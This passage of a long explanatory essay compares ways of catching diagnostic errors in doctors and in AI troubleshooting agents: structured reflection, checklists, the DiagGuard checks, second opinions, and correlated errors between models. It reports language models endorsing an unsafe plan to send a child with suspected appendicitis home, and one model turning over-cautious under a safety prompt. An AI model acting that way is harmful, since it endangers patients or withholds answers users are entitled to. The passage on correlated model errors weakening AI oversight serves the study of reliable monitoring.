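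In both groups, residents spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right. Harder cases probably account for much of the extra time, as with the failed agent investigations in the study by Lu and colleagues, so the difference doesn't show that thinking longer causes errors. Comparing the two instructions is more informative, but the careful group spent only 20 seconds more per case (89 against 69). The experiment is therefore good evidence that telling residents to be careful is useless, but weaker evidence about the effect of serious deliberation.

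Two other trials also found no improvement. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery, gave one group 15 minutes for a set of written cases and the other 30. The group given 30 minutes took 68 seconds per case instead of 52 and made no fewer errors. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a mnemonic, "SLOW", in a randomised trial with volunteers from Britain, Ireland and North America, using online cases designed to induce bias. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, the mnemonic made no difference to accuracy.

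### Structured reflection applied to the memory fault

Silvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who both support the knowledge view, developed deliberate reflection, a more demanding procedure. *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* describes it as a systematic review of the grounds for the first diagnosis, followed by a search for alternatives. A doctor writes down the diagnosis and lists the findings that support it, those that count against it and those it doesn't explain. The doctor then does the same for other candidates and ranks them all.

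Suppose an AI agent investigating the nginx-thrift fault has seen that the pods keep running out of memory and that a restart helps for a while, and has written "memory leak" as its diagnosis. If it fills in the lists, both findings support a leak and nothing contradicts it. But a traffic surge or a low memory limit would also explain the out-of-memory kills, so the agent can't yet tell from the lists which hypothesis is right.

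The empty "against" column is still useful, because it raises the question of what could go there. If a leak is the whole explanation, memory use should climb towards the 256Mi in the template. To check this, the agent has to look at a live pod, where it finds a limit of 16Mi. Then the lists look quite different:

| Hypothesis | Findings for | Findings against | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
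| Memory leak | Repeated kills; a restart helps for a while | The kills come at 16Mi, far below 256Mi | Why a brand-new pod has a limit of 16Mi |
| Traffic surge | Repeated kills | None, unless request counts turn out to be flat | Why a brand-new pod has a limit of 16Mi |
| Wrong limit in the template | The live pod's limit is too low | The template has the correct limit | Why the pod differs from its template |
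| A webhook changes new pods | The template is correct, but new pods have 16Mi | None so far | Which webhook is responsible |

The last column matters most here. Request counts might have risen, which would support the surge hypothesis, but a surge would not explain the 16Mi limit.

To fill in the table correctly, the agent has to read the live pod's limit, which is new evidence, and know that webhooks can change a limit but leaks can't. An agent without that knowledge could complete every cell and still blame a leak. So the procedure should help most when an agent has the relevant knowledge but hasn't used it, or when an empty cell prompts a useful query.

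### What reflection does for doctors and students

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment by Mamede in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. In another of Mamede's experiments, reflection counteracted availability bias in residents. The review notes that the residents in the first experiment may have done better simply because they had more time. That seems less likely because extra time helped the Canadian residents little, though they had only 20 seconds more.

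Reflection can also help doctors avoid accepting someone else's wrong diagnosis. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of training in orthopaedics, cites a study of 79 third-year residents who diagnosed written cases that came with a referral diagnosis. When that diagnosis was misleading, reflection reduced how often they confirmed it, from 25.9% to 17.6% of cases. When it was correct, reflection raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%. Reflection seems to have helped them weigh the evidence better, because simply becoming more suspicious of referrals would have lowered their accuracy on the cases with correct ones.

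Other trials found no benefit. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, compared a short and a long version of guided reflection with first impressions. Neither version made their 186 students more accurate. The students were in their fourth and fifth years, so the result fits the idea that reflection helps only when people have enough knowledge to draw on.

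More experienced doctors still make many errors after reflecting. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, physicians working on kidney cases improved significantly when they analysed their first ideas. About a third of their final diagnoses were still wrong, although each case contained enough information to get it right. Every group used some reasoning strategy, so the study didn't measure how much the physicians would have improved by trying again without one.

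Meta-analyses give a better idea of the size of the benefit than any one of these trials. They express it as a standardised effect:

effect size = (average score with the check − average score without it) / standard deviation of scores

Prakash and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, estimated the effect of guided reflection at 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covered 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 participants, on tools meant for use at work rather than for teaching. Without three experiments that trained people with the tool before measuring its effect, the estimated effect was 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29).

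If scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.20 means that the average doctor with a tool does better than about 58% of doctors without one, and an effect of 0.38 means about 65%. If the standard deviation of test scores is 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.20 is a gain of four points. For a doctor diagnosing a patient, 0.20 is probably the better guide, because the earlier review also covered educational uses.

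The 2022 meta-analysis found no significant differences between subgroups, which casts doubt on the conclusion, based on a handful of separate trials, that reflection helps residents and not students. The difference could still exist, because subgroup comparisons often have too little data to detect it. I would put more weight on case difficulty, because *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* also finds the benefit mainly in cases that aren't straightforward.

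Doctors also don't seem to keep up the habit on their own. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents studied examples of the procedure and explained it on video. One to three weeks later they diagnosed new cases without a reminder, and they were no more accurate than a control group and listed no more contradictory findings. The residents may already have been reflecting, since the cases were difficult. If they had instead stopped using the procedure, engineers can avoid this problem with an agent by having the harness require the check every time.

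Martínez and Martínez argue that different biases need different checks. They recommend a delay or several initial hypotheses to counter anchoring, and a search for contrary evidence to counter confirmation bias. The proposal is reasonable, but in practice it is hard to know which bias is present, and structured reflection already includes considering several hypotheses and searching for contrary evidence.

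Most of these results come from written cases. Khan and colleagues note that doctors' thinking is studied mainly in experiments and simulations. The emergency medicine review does describe hospital doctors who used a guided reflection tool to review their patients' readmissions. They changed how they planned discharges, and 30-day readmissions fell and stayed lower. But this result concerns discharge planning, so it can't show that their diagnoses improved.

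### Checklists for a particular complaint

A list of possible diagnoses can remind a doctor of a disease they would not think of through reflection alone. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested the effect of such a list separately from the effect of being told to think of alternatives. They randomly assigned 90 advanced medical students to four groups, each of which worked through six computer-based cases. One group had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them at the end. Two groups had the same instruction plus a list of 17 diagnoses for the patient's main complaint. The lists helped only when they included the correct diagnosis.

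The knowledge view easily explains this, because the useful part of the list was its content. But if the real disease is not on the list, a doctor who rejects 16 of the 17 diagnoses may still feel sure of the last one.

The other checklist trials had mixed results. The systematic review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* describes two Canadian studies in which checklists improved diagnosis in cardiology. In one, the participants were experts verifying their own diagnoses. Another study found no difference between using a symptom checklist and usual care. The trainee surgeons in *Diagnostic Errors* also made about as many errors with differential diagnosis checklists as without them.

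An engineer could write a similar list of reasons why pods run out of memory: leaks, traffic surges, wrong limits in the template and webhooks that change new pods. The list would probably help an agent whose hypotheses did not include webhooks. The medical results suggest that it would not help with a fault outside the list and might mislead the agent, so it should end with an instruction to keep looking if no entry explains all the findings.

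### When a second look makes the diagnosis worse

A check can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Whether it improves accuracy overall depends on how often that happens, and on how many answers were right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × chance of correcting a wrong answer) − (share right × chance of spoiling a right answer)

Suppose a check corrects 20% of wrong answers but makes 10% of right answers wrong. On hard cases, where 40% of first answers are right, accuracy rises by 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 8 percentage points. On easy cases, where 90% are right, the same check lowers accuracy by 7 points. At 90% accuracy, a check has to correct wrong answers at no less than nine times the rate at which it makes right answers wrong to avoid lowering accuracy.

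This may partly explain why reflection works better on difficult cases. It could also explain why some students got worse, because someone who doesn't know which findings distinguish two diseases is likely to correct fewer errors and abandon more correct answers. The practical advice for both doctors and agents is to use demanding checks only when a case is hard or a finding doesn't fit. However, hard cases can be difficult to recognize, because a wrong diagnosis can feel routine.

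### DiagGuard's checks on a troubleshooting agent

Lu and colleagues turned their list of agent failures (not gathering evidence, misreading it or overriding it) into a set of checks called DiagGuard. Its two parts work through prompts and tools and contain no hints about the answer.

Before the agent's first query, the Grounder gives it a profile of the available data, so that it doesn't have to guess from the names of database tables which kinds of evidence exist. Before the investigation, the Verifier has the agent audit its plan for evidence that agents often skip or misread. When the agent drafts a diagnosis, the Verifier makes it reconcile that diagnosis with the evidence it has collected.

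The researchers tested each part separately on 400 incidents in an online shop, using the ThinkDepth.ai harness and the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. They ran every version five times.

| Version | Correct service named | Rounds of queries | Tokens per incident | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 43.5% | 14.1 | 177,000 | $0.09 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | 19.2 | 344,000 | $0.17 |
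| Grounder only | 48.0% | 16.3 | 212,000 | $0.10 |
| Both | 52.5% | 18.7 | 319,000 | $0.16 |

With both parts, the agent found the faulty service in about 36 more of the 400 incidents, a gain of 9.0 percentage points. The standard deviation in accuracy between repeated runs was only 0.6 to 1.6 points, so one lucky run doesn't explain the gain. Separately, the parts added 4.1 and 4.5 points. These sum to almost the same gain as using both, which suggests that the parts correct different failures.

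The Grounder improved results slightly more than the Verifier and used far fewer tokens. It used 20% more than the plain agent, while the Verifier used almost twice as many as the plain agent. Telling an agent what evidence exists seems to help at least as much as telling it to check its reasoning. This is roughly what one would expect from the medical trials, since a complaint-specific list also supplies content, though the Grounder supplies a profile of the data rather than a list of causes.

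Lu and colleagues also tried DiagGuard in 14 combinations of harness, model and test system, and accuracy rose in all of them, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. The largest gain was with mABC, a harness that doesn't normally go back for more evidence and that started from an accuracy of only 3.5%. Twelve of the 14 comparisons used just 57 incidents, so a gain of 3.5 points there means two more correct answers. The fact that accuracy rose in every comparison is more convincing than the size of any one gain.

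The researchers also counted how often each failure occurred on those 57 incidents, over 684 runs with DiagGuard and 684 without. With DiagGuard, the share of runs in which an agent claimed a link between two services without testing it fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. The share in which an agent abandoned a source of evidence after an error or empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. The share in which an agent misinterpreted telemetry rose from 11.8% to 13.6%, but this change was not significant.

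Lu and colleagues suggest that DiagGuard improves how agents gather evidence but doesn't fully address how they interpret it. The knowledge view predicts this too. A prompt can remind an agent to query the link between two services, but an agent that misunderstands the result will probably misunderstand it again during the audit.

In the earlier study by Kim and colleagues, a prompt describing common pitfalls hardly helped Claude Sonnet 4. DiagGuard also describes pitfalls, but it adds information about the data and intervenes again when the agent is about to commit. The models and test systems also differed, so we can't tell which difference made DiagGuard work.

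### What safety prompts prevent and what they cost

Handler and colleagues tested a simpler remedy on the five medical models whose premature closure they had measured. They added an instruction to abstain when uncertain, ask for missing information, refer urgent cases and refuse unsafe requests. The table shows how often each model still committed to an answer when it shouldn't have, and the last row gives the five models' average without the instruction.

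| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | Health conversations | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65% | 66% | 19% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 29% | 34% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 45% | 28% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53% | 48% | 38% | 82% |
| Average without the instruction | 71% | 70% | 30% | 78% |

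The instruction helped every model on every test. On the multiple-choice questions, the average fell from about 70% to 48%. All five models still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the adversarial queries.

Grok 3 improved most on the multiple-choice questions, with its rate of answering unanswerable MedQA questions falling from 75% to 29%, but it also became over-cautious and answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. For the other four models, that rate fell by about 18 percentage points, while accuracy on intact questions fell by only 1.0 point. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction is worthwhile for those four models once about one question in 20 has no right answer. In Handler and colleagues' test, half the questions had no right answer. In health conversations that already contained enough information, models asked for clarification or referred the patient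 in an average of 3.5% of cases both with and without the instruction, so it did not appear to make them over-cautious.

A safety instruction does little when a model already identifies the danger but complies anyway. One adversarial query was a request for notes sending a five-year-old home with oral antibiotics despite fever and strong signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan with and without the safety instruction, even in some responses that named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis.

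A model can also give fewer premature answers without making better diagnoses. With the instruction, Grok 3 told the patient with hand tremors to see a healthcare provider and explained when to seek emergency care, instead of giving a long list of causes. Its score against the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75, which was deserved because the patient had given so little information. But the new response came no closer to identifying the cause of the tremors. Similarly, an agent that reports "cause not established" may prevent a harmful repair, but someone still has to find the fault.

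### Correcting an answer without new evidence

DiagGuard doesn't show whether an agent can find its own mistakes by rereading the information it already has. Agents ran 19.2 rounds of queries with the Verifier instead of 14.1, so they may have changed their answers because of what they found in the extra rounds. The safety prompts don't show this either, because the models received them before answering and had no first answer to correct. Some models in the blood cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues corrected early diagnoses, but they could request new evidence in each round.

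A second look without much guidance seems to do little to improve people's diagnoses. The emergency medicine review describes a study in which trainees gave a first diagnosis, reflected and then could revise it, but their accuracy improved only minimally.

Engineers could test this by pausing an investigation once the agent reaches a diagnosis and continuing with three copies of the agent. The first would review its evidence with no access to the system, the second would review it and could run five more rounds of queries, and the third could run the five rounds but would not be told to review. Comparing the first copy's diagnoses before and after the review would show how many errors it corrected and how many correct diagnoses it changed to wrong ones. If the third copy did as well as the second, the extra evidence would explain any improvement and the self-check would be unnecessary.

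In the nginx-thrift case, the first copy could succeed only if the agent had already read the live pod's limit and overlooked what it meant. If the agent had never read the limit, it could not work out by reflecting on the kills that the limit was 16Mi. At best, it could name the missing observation. A harness should therefore require the agent to run the query that its review calls for before it submits a diagnosis.

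## What a second opinion catches and when two opinions fail together

A doctor or agent who rechecks their own diagnosis still has the same gaps in knowledge and evidence. A second doctor or agent may have different gaps, and can then catch errors that the first would miss no matter how often they rechecked.

Second opinions come in several forms. In blind rereading, a reviewer examines the same scan, tissue sample or logs without knowing the first diagnosis. More often the reviewer does know it, as when a specialist receives a referral letter. Pooling combines the answers of several people who worked on the case separately. A team can also appoint a challenger to argue against the leading diagnosis, whether or not they agree with it.

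Knowing the first diagnosis can narrow a reviewer's search. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* describes an experiment in which medical interns read six cases with referral letters. Each letter suggested the correct diagnosis, a wrong one or none. The suggestions made no difference to the interns' accuracy, but interns who received one considered fewer diagnoses. A shorter list leaves fewer alternatives if the leading diagnosis later proves wrong.

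### What changed for patients referred to the Mayo Clinic

The best-known figures on second opinions come from *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017). The study compared the referral diagnosis with the final diagnosis for 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010.

| Final diagnosis compared with the referral diagnosis | Patients | Share |
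|---|---|---|
| The same | 36 | 12.6% |
| Better defined or refined | 188 | 65.7% |
| Distinctly different | 62 | 21.7% |

In its press release, the Mayo Clinic added the last two rows and announced that "as many as 88 percent" of such patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis. That is true but makes the referring clinicians look worse than they were. If a family doctor writes "anaemia" and a specialist finds that a bleeding ulcer caused it, the specialist has refined the diagnosis, which is what the referral was for. Only the 62 distinctly different diagnoses suggest possible errors. Allowing for sampling error, their share could be anywhere from about 17% to 27%.

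Even this share doesn't measure how often primary care diagnoses are wrong. Clinicians refer patients when they are unsure or the treatment isn't working, so a referral sample contains unusually many hard cases. It may miss patients whose doctors are confident but wrong. James Naessens, who led the research, said in a press release quoted by UPI that he was also troubled by "the patients we assume are not being referred at all".

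The study can't show why the diagnoses changed, either. Mayo's specialists had more expertise, but they also saw the patients later and could order more tests. The comparison also treats the final diagnosis as correct, though the first clinician may have been right about some patients.

The figures are very different in other groups of patients. In the studies covered by *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, doctors confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* found only two studies with data on diagnostic agreement, one reporting 53% and the other 96%. In the first, the second opinion confirmed that the patient needed surgery in only 143 of 425 cases. Because agreement varies this much, a disagreement is a reason to investigate further but is little evidence of which doctor is right.

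*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* is more useful because its reviewers recorded what led to each change. Of 120 cancer patients, 13 (11%) received a new diagnosis that changed their treatment in a way expected to affect their health or survival. The share ranged from 3% for colorectal cancer to 17% for head and neck cancer. There were nine such changes among the 90 patients without myeloma, a blood cancer. Five came from rereading scans made elsewhere, so a second look at existing evidence can be enough, but none came from rereading the pathology.

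### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two reviewers each make a wrong diagnosis with probability p. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability p². If their errors tend to fall on the same cases, the probability is higher:

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong on the same cases. In the table, each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time.

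| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Only one wrong | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong three times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The second reviewer is just as accurate overall but much less useful as a check, being right in only 40% of the cases the first gets wrong, instead of 80%.

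Agreement is also less reassuring when reviewers' errors are correlated. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time and, in the worst case, two wrong reviewers always give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). With a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 86% (72 out of 84), not much better than a single reviewer.

Reviewers' errors can correlate even if they never speak to each other. Some cases are hard for everyone, and people with the same training tend to have the same gaps. Reviewers may also rely on the same misleading evidence. The doctors who diagnosed vasculitis had consulted three specialties, but if all three specialties relied on the biopsy that showed inflammation, their opinions were not independent.

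*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, puts a number on the loss. Participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. The researchers then combined their answers by majority vote, which raised accuracy to 70.5%. With independent errors it would have reached 75.6%, which is what the binomial formula gives for three people:

0.678³ + 3 × 0.678² × 0.322 = 0.756

Shared errors therefore removed about two thirds of the benefit these committees could have had from voting. Participants who had AI assistance while diagnosing shared fewer errors and gained more from voting, although one might have expected people who use the same tool to make the same mistakes. Perhaps the AI corrected the mistakes that many people make and left the more individual ones.

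### Pooling the answers of many doctors

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, tested pooled diagnoses on 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students practise on teaching cases. The 2,069 users had each worked alone and submitted a ranked list of diagnoses. The researchers then formed random groups of two to nine users and merged their lists, giving 1 point to a user's first choice, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third, and so on.

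Suppose one doctor lists pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia, while another lists pneumonia, then heart failure, then embolism. Pneumonia gets 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 points and embolism gets 1 + 1/3 = 1.33, so pneumonia comes first on the merged list although only one doctor ranked it first.

An answer counted as correct if one of the top three diagnoses was right. Individuals scored 62.5%, pairs about 75%, groups of five about 80% and groups of nine 85.6%. More than half of the gain from one person to nine came from adding the second person. Pairs of non-specialists outperformed specialists working on cases from their own field, by 77.7% to 66.3%, though this comparison used only 166 cases.

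Groups of nine beat individuals by 19.7 points even when the researchers used only each person's first choice and scored only the group's first choice, so the groups' advantage doesn't come only from their fuller merged lists.

If the two members of each pair had made errors independently, at least one would have listed the right diagnosis in 86% of cases. Pairs fell short of this partly because both members tended to miss the same cases, and partly because a correct diagnosis listed by only one member could drop out of the merged top three.

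Each case had an intended answer and supplied the relevant findings, so nobody in these groups had to decide what to ask the patient or which test to order. Most of the users were residents, fellows or students who had chosen to practise on the site. Barnett and colleagues call for a study in a clinical setting.

### Mixed groups of doctors and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used the same website to ask whether models should join such groups. For 2,133 written cases, they combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models. Software matched different names for the same disease, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". The merging rule again favoured diagnoses near the top of a list and gave more weight to sources that had been accurate on a separate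 set of cases.

Groups that combined physicians and models were the most accurate. Adding one model made both individual physicians and physician groups more accurate, and adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another physician. Adding a physician also improved every model's accuracy, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

A weaker partner can improve a stronger one if it is right on cases the stronger one gets wrong. When a model's five suggestions didn't include the correct diagnosis, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Models listed 31% to 51% of the diagnoses that a physician had missed.

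These figures are enough to estimate the correlation between a doctor's errors and a model's. When error rates differ, the formula becomes:

P(both wrong) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The best model failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases, and an individual physician failed in 49%. Both failed in about 24%, compared with the 17% we would expect if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is about 0.3, and it is almost the same for the worst model, which failed in 54% of cases. Doctors' and models' errors are therefore far from independent, but they differ enough for each to catch a good share of what the other misses.

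A model's second opinion helps less as the group of physicians grows. Groups of five physicians missed the correct diagnosis in only 22% of cases, and a model supplied it in 17% to 32% of those missed cases.

Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice, because the website's editors may have left out both very rare and very ordinary cases. Two of the researchers co-founded the Human Diagnosis Project and have a financial interest in it. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. A current model would miss fewer of these diagnoses, and the study doesn't show whether doctors would still supply 30% of the ones it missed.

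Zöller and colleagues also mention a cheaper arrangement, in which a hospital asks another expert only if the first doctor is unsure or disagrees with a group of models. This saves most of the cost of a routine second opinion, but it doesn't catch the error when the doctor and the models confidently agree on the wrong disease.

### How often language models make the same mistake

The easiest way for engineers to get a second opinion on an agent's diagnosis is to ask another model. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models listed the right disease in their top five in 59.0% of cases on average, and combinations of three did so in 75.3%. The gain didn't depend on GPT-4, the strongest model, since without it single models still averaged 54.6% and combinations of three averaged 70.0%.

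But the average single model is a weak baseline, because an engineer would normally choose the best one. Zöller and colleagues found that all five models combined clearly beat the best single model when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top five counted. When only the first diagnosis counted, the group did about as well as the best model. Pooling models is therefore better supported for writing a differential diagnosis than for picking the final answer.

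Zöller and colleagues also found that models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both answers were wrong. This is a separate problem from the correlation in the formula. When two reviewers give the same wrong answer, nobody has a reason to look further, because there is no disagreement to show that at least one of them has made a mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a much larger scale, with more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had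 built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

In the earlier example, two reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of cases. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, both endorse the same wrong diagnosis in about 7% of all cases. These measurements come from tests other than troubleshooting, so the real figure for two agents diagnosing a failing computer system could be higher or lower.

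Running the same system again can be even less informative. Su and colleagues ran their Jev diagnosis program five times on each of 21 faults. It passed all five attempts on 16 faults and failed all five on the other 5, so a majority vote would have scored 76.2%, the same as a single run. This program is unusually consistent because ordinary code collects the evidence in the same way each time. Agents that choose their own queries probably vary more between runs, so a vote could change their results. Still, an engineer should not treat five matching answers from one system as five independent confirmations.

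A different harness can at least reveal a shared error. In the SREGym problem with the missing frontend setting, the same model gave one wrong diagnosis under Stratus and a different wrong one under Claude Code. An engineer might have believed either diagnosis alone, but the disagreement would show that the cause was still in doubt.

### Engineers and models reading the same graphs

*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing in computing to Zöller's comparison. It contains 750 multiple-choice questions about graphs of metrics from 63 real incidents at Datadog. Some questions ask whether a graph shows anything abnormal, and harder ones ask when the abnormality began or whether it came before a change in another graph. Two experts in monitoring computer systems answered a sample of 188 questions and averaged 72.7% correct. GPT-5 answered 62.7% of the full set correctly.

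Both experts were wrong on 23 of the sampled questions, and GPT-5 answered 11 of these correctly. GPT-5 was wrong on 58, and at least one expert answered 46 of these correctly, though this comparison slightly favors the experts because they had two chances to be right. All three were wrong on 12 questions, whereas we would expect about seven if errors were independent.

The experts and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. The experts tended to misread fine details of a graph or the instructions, which Xie and colleagues attribute partly to a tedious task and graphs the experts couldn't interact with. The models' mistakes were more often gaps in knowledge of the field or inconsistent answers.

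Xie and colleagues calculate that an expert and a model together could reach 87.2% accuracy. This figure assumes a perfect judge who picks the right answer whenever either of them gives it, but the study included no such judge. Someone who couldn't tell which answer was right might choose at random, and accuracy would then be the average of the expert's and the model's. GPT-5 was right on about 69% of the sampled questions, so random choice would give about 71%, slightly worse than the experts alone.

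The gap between 71% and 87% shows how much depends on settling disagreements well. Voting can settle them in a large group, because wrong answers tend to be spread across several diagnoses, leaving the right one with the most votes. Two reviewers who disagree have one vote each, so they need to check something their hypotheses predict differently, such as the memory limit of a new pod. ARFBench tests whether graphs are read correctly, which is only one step in finding a cause.

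### Microsoft's panel with an assigned challenger

In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps the differential diagnosis up to date and another chooses tests. A third, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. A fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

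In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI starts with a short description of the patient and has to ask for every further finding, and each test adds to the total cost. With OpenAI's o3 model, the panel diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly. A more expensive version, which combined several panels, reached 85.5%. Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20% on a subset of the cases.

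The comparison with physicians drew the most attention and the most criticism. The physicians were generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists, and they weren't allowed to use search engines, reference works or AI. At work, doctors can look things up and ask colleagues. All the patients also had a serious or unusual disease, so the test couldn't show how often the panel would wrongly diagnose a healthy person.

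A better comparison for judging the challenger is between the panel and the same model working alone. o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time, and the standard panel improved on that by only about one percentage point. The panel's main advantage was lower cost, as it ordered about $2,400 of tests per case, compared with about $7,850 for o3 alone. That saving is a real benefit, but it suggests that the panel chose tests better more than that it caught errors. The challenger's own contribution is unknown because the comparison added all five roles at once.

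We would expect a small gain in accuracy from the arithmetic, because one model played every role and the challenger had the same gaps in knowledge as the colleague it challenged. An assigned challenger can still make sure someone asks what would count against the diagnosis, much like the "against" column in structured reflection.

### Reading the first agent's account or gathering new evidence

Su and colleagues first tried Jev as an aid to an agent, before they built their program without one. The agent diagnosed and repaired the incidents, while Jev helped rank the tests the agent proposed and reviewed the evidence before the agent submitted its diagnosis. Jev issues no commands, so it can judge only the evidence it receives. It might detect that nothing in that evidence supports a memory leak, but it can't retrieve a memory limit that the agent never looked up.

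*Jev this, Jev that* (Sarajčić, 2026) describes a developer's project that divides the checking sensibly. Jev reads the notes that a coding agent leaves after working on a change and identifies what the agent reports about each requirement. If the agent reports that it can't meet one, the work can pause. Tests and a separate reviewer still check whether the agent did what it claimed. Sarajčić also tried using Jev to judge directly whether a code change completed a task, but it too often labeled finished work incomplete. This is only one developer's experience, but any reviewer can raise false alarms, which take time and can push an agent away from a correct answer. Saha and Husain (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warn that many people leave the cut-off score of a decision model like Jev at the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

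The errors a reviewing agent can catch depend on the information it receives. The table applies this to the nginx-thrift fault, where the first agent has blamed a memory leak.

| What the reviewer receives | What it could catch | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent's summary | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the facts in the summary | A 16Mi limit that the summary leaves out |
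| The full trajectory | A 16Mi limit that the agent read and ignored, or the lack of any comparison with the template | The limit itself, if the agent never read it |
| The trajectory and access to the system | The limit, by reading it from a live pod | Causes it doesn't consider because the trajectory points to a leak |
| Access to the system, but not the first diagnosis | The limit, without having been steered towards a leak | Anything that both agents fail to look for |

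The failures that Lu and colleagues classified suggest how much these differences matter. In about half or more of each model's failed runs, the agent claimed a link between two services without testing it. A reviewer with the trajectory could see that the test was missing, but someone would have to run it to find out whether the link existed. Most of Sonnet's failures also involved telemetry that the agent had misinterpreted. A reviewer could find that mistake without new queries if it understood the telemetry better than the first agent did, but a copy of the same model probably wouldn't.

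These two remedies can be combined. A second agent, preferably built on a different model, investigates the live system before it sees the first diagnosis. The harness then compares the two answers and the evidence behind them. If they disagree, the agents look for an observation that would distinguish their hypotheses. If they agree, the harness checks whether they relied on different evidence, because two agents that both read "OOMKilled" and answered "memory leak" have contributed only one observation. This design follows from the arithmetic and the medical results on pooling, but no experiment has yet compared it with a reviewer who only reads the first agent's account. It also roughly doubles the work of an investigation, and during an outage the second agent's queries may put extra load on an already degraded system.

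## Whether people should see the AI's answer before forming their own

A harness can easily hide the first diagnosis from a second agent. Hiding it from an engineer or a doctor is harder to justify, because they would have to repeat much of the work the AI has already done. Supporters of showing the AI's answer first say that it saves time and can suggest causes the person might never have considered. Opponents worry about anchoring, since the person is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes and may be less able to do so after reading its answer.

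### What each order asks of the reviewer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first start with a finished hypothesis, so they have to think of causes the AI left out and look for evidence against its hypothesis. An engineer who reads that the nginx-thrift pod has a memory leak will probably open the memory graph and may never check the pod's limit.

If people form their own answer before seeing the AI's, they have to investigate alone and commit to a conclusion. If the AI's answer differs, they have to judge which has better support, and perhaps give up the one they just worked for.

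The better order depends largely on how often the AI is right:

accuracy of the pair = P(AI right) × P(person right | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(person right | AI wrong)

Suppose people who see the AI's answer first end up right 95% of the time when the AI is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Suppose people who form their own answer before seeing the AI's are less easily swayed, and end up right 85% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong.

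| AI's own accuracy | Pair, AI first | Pair, person first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
| 75% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

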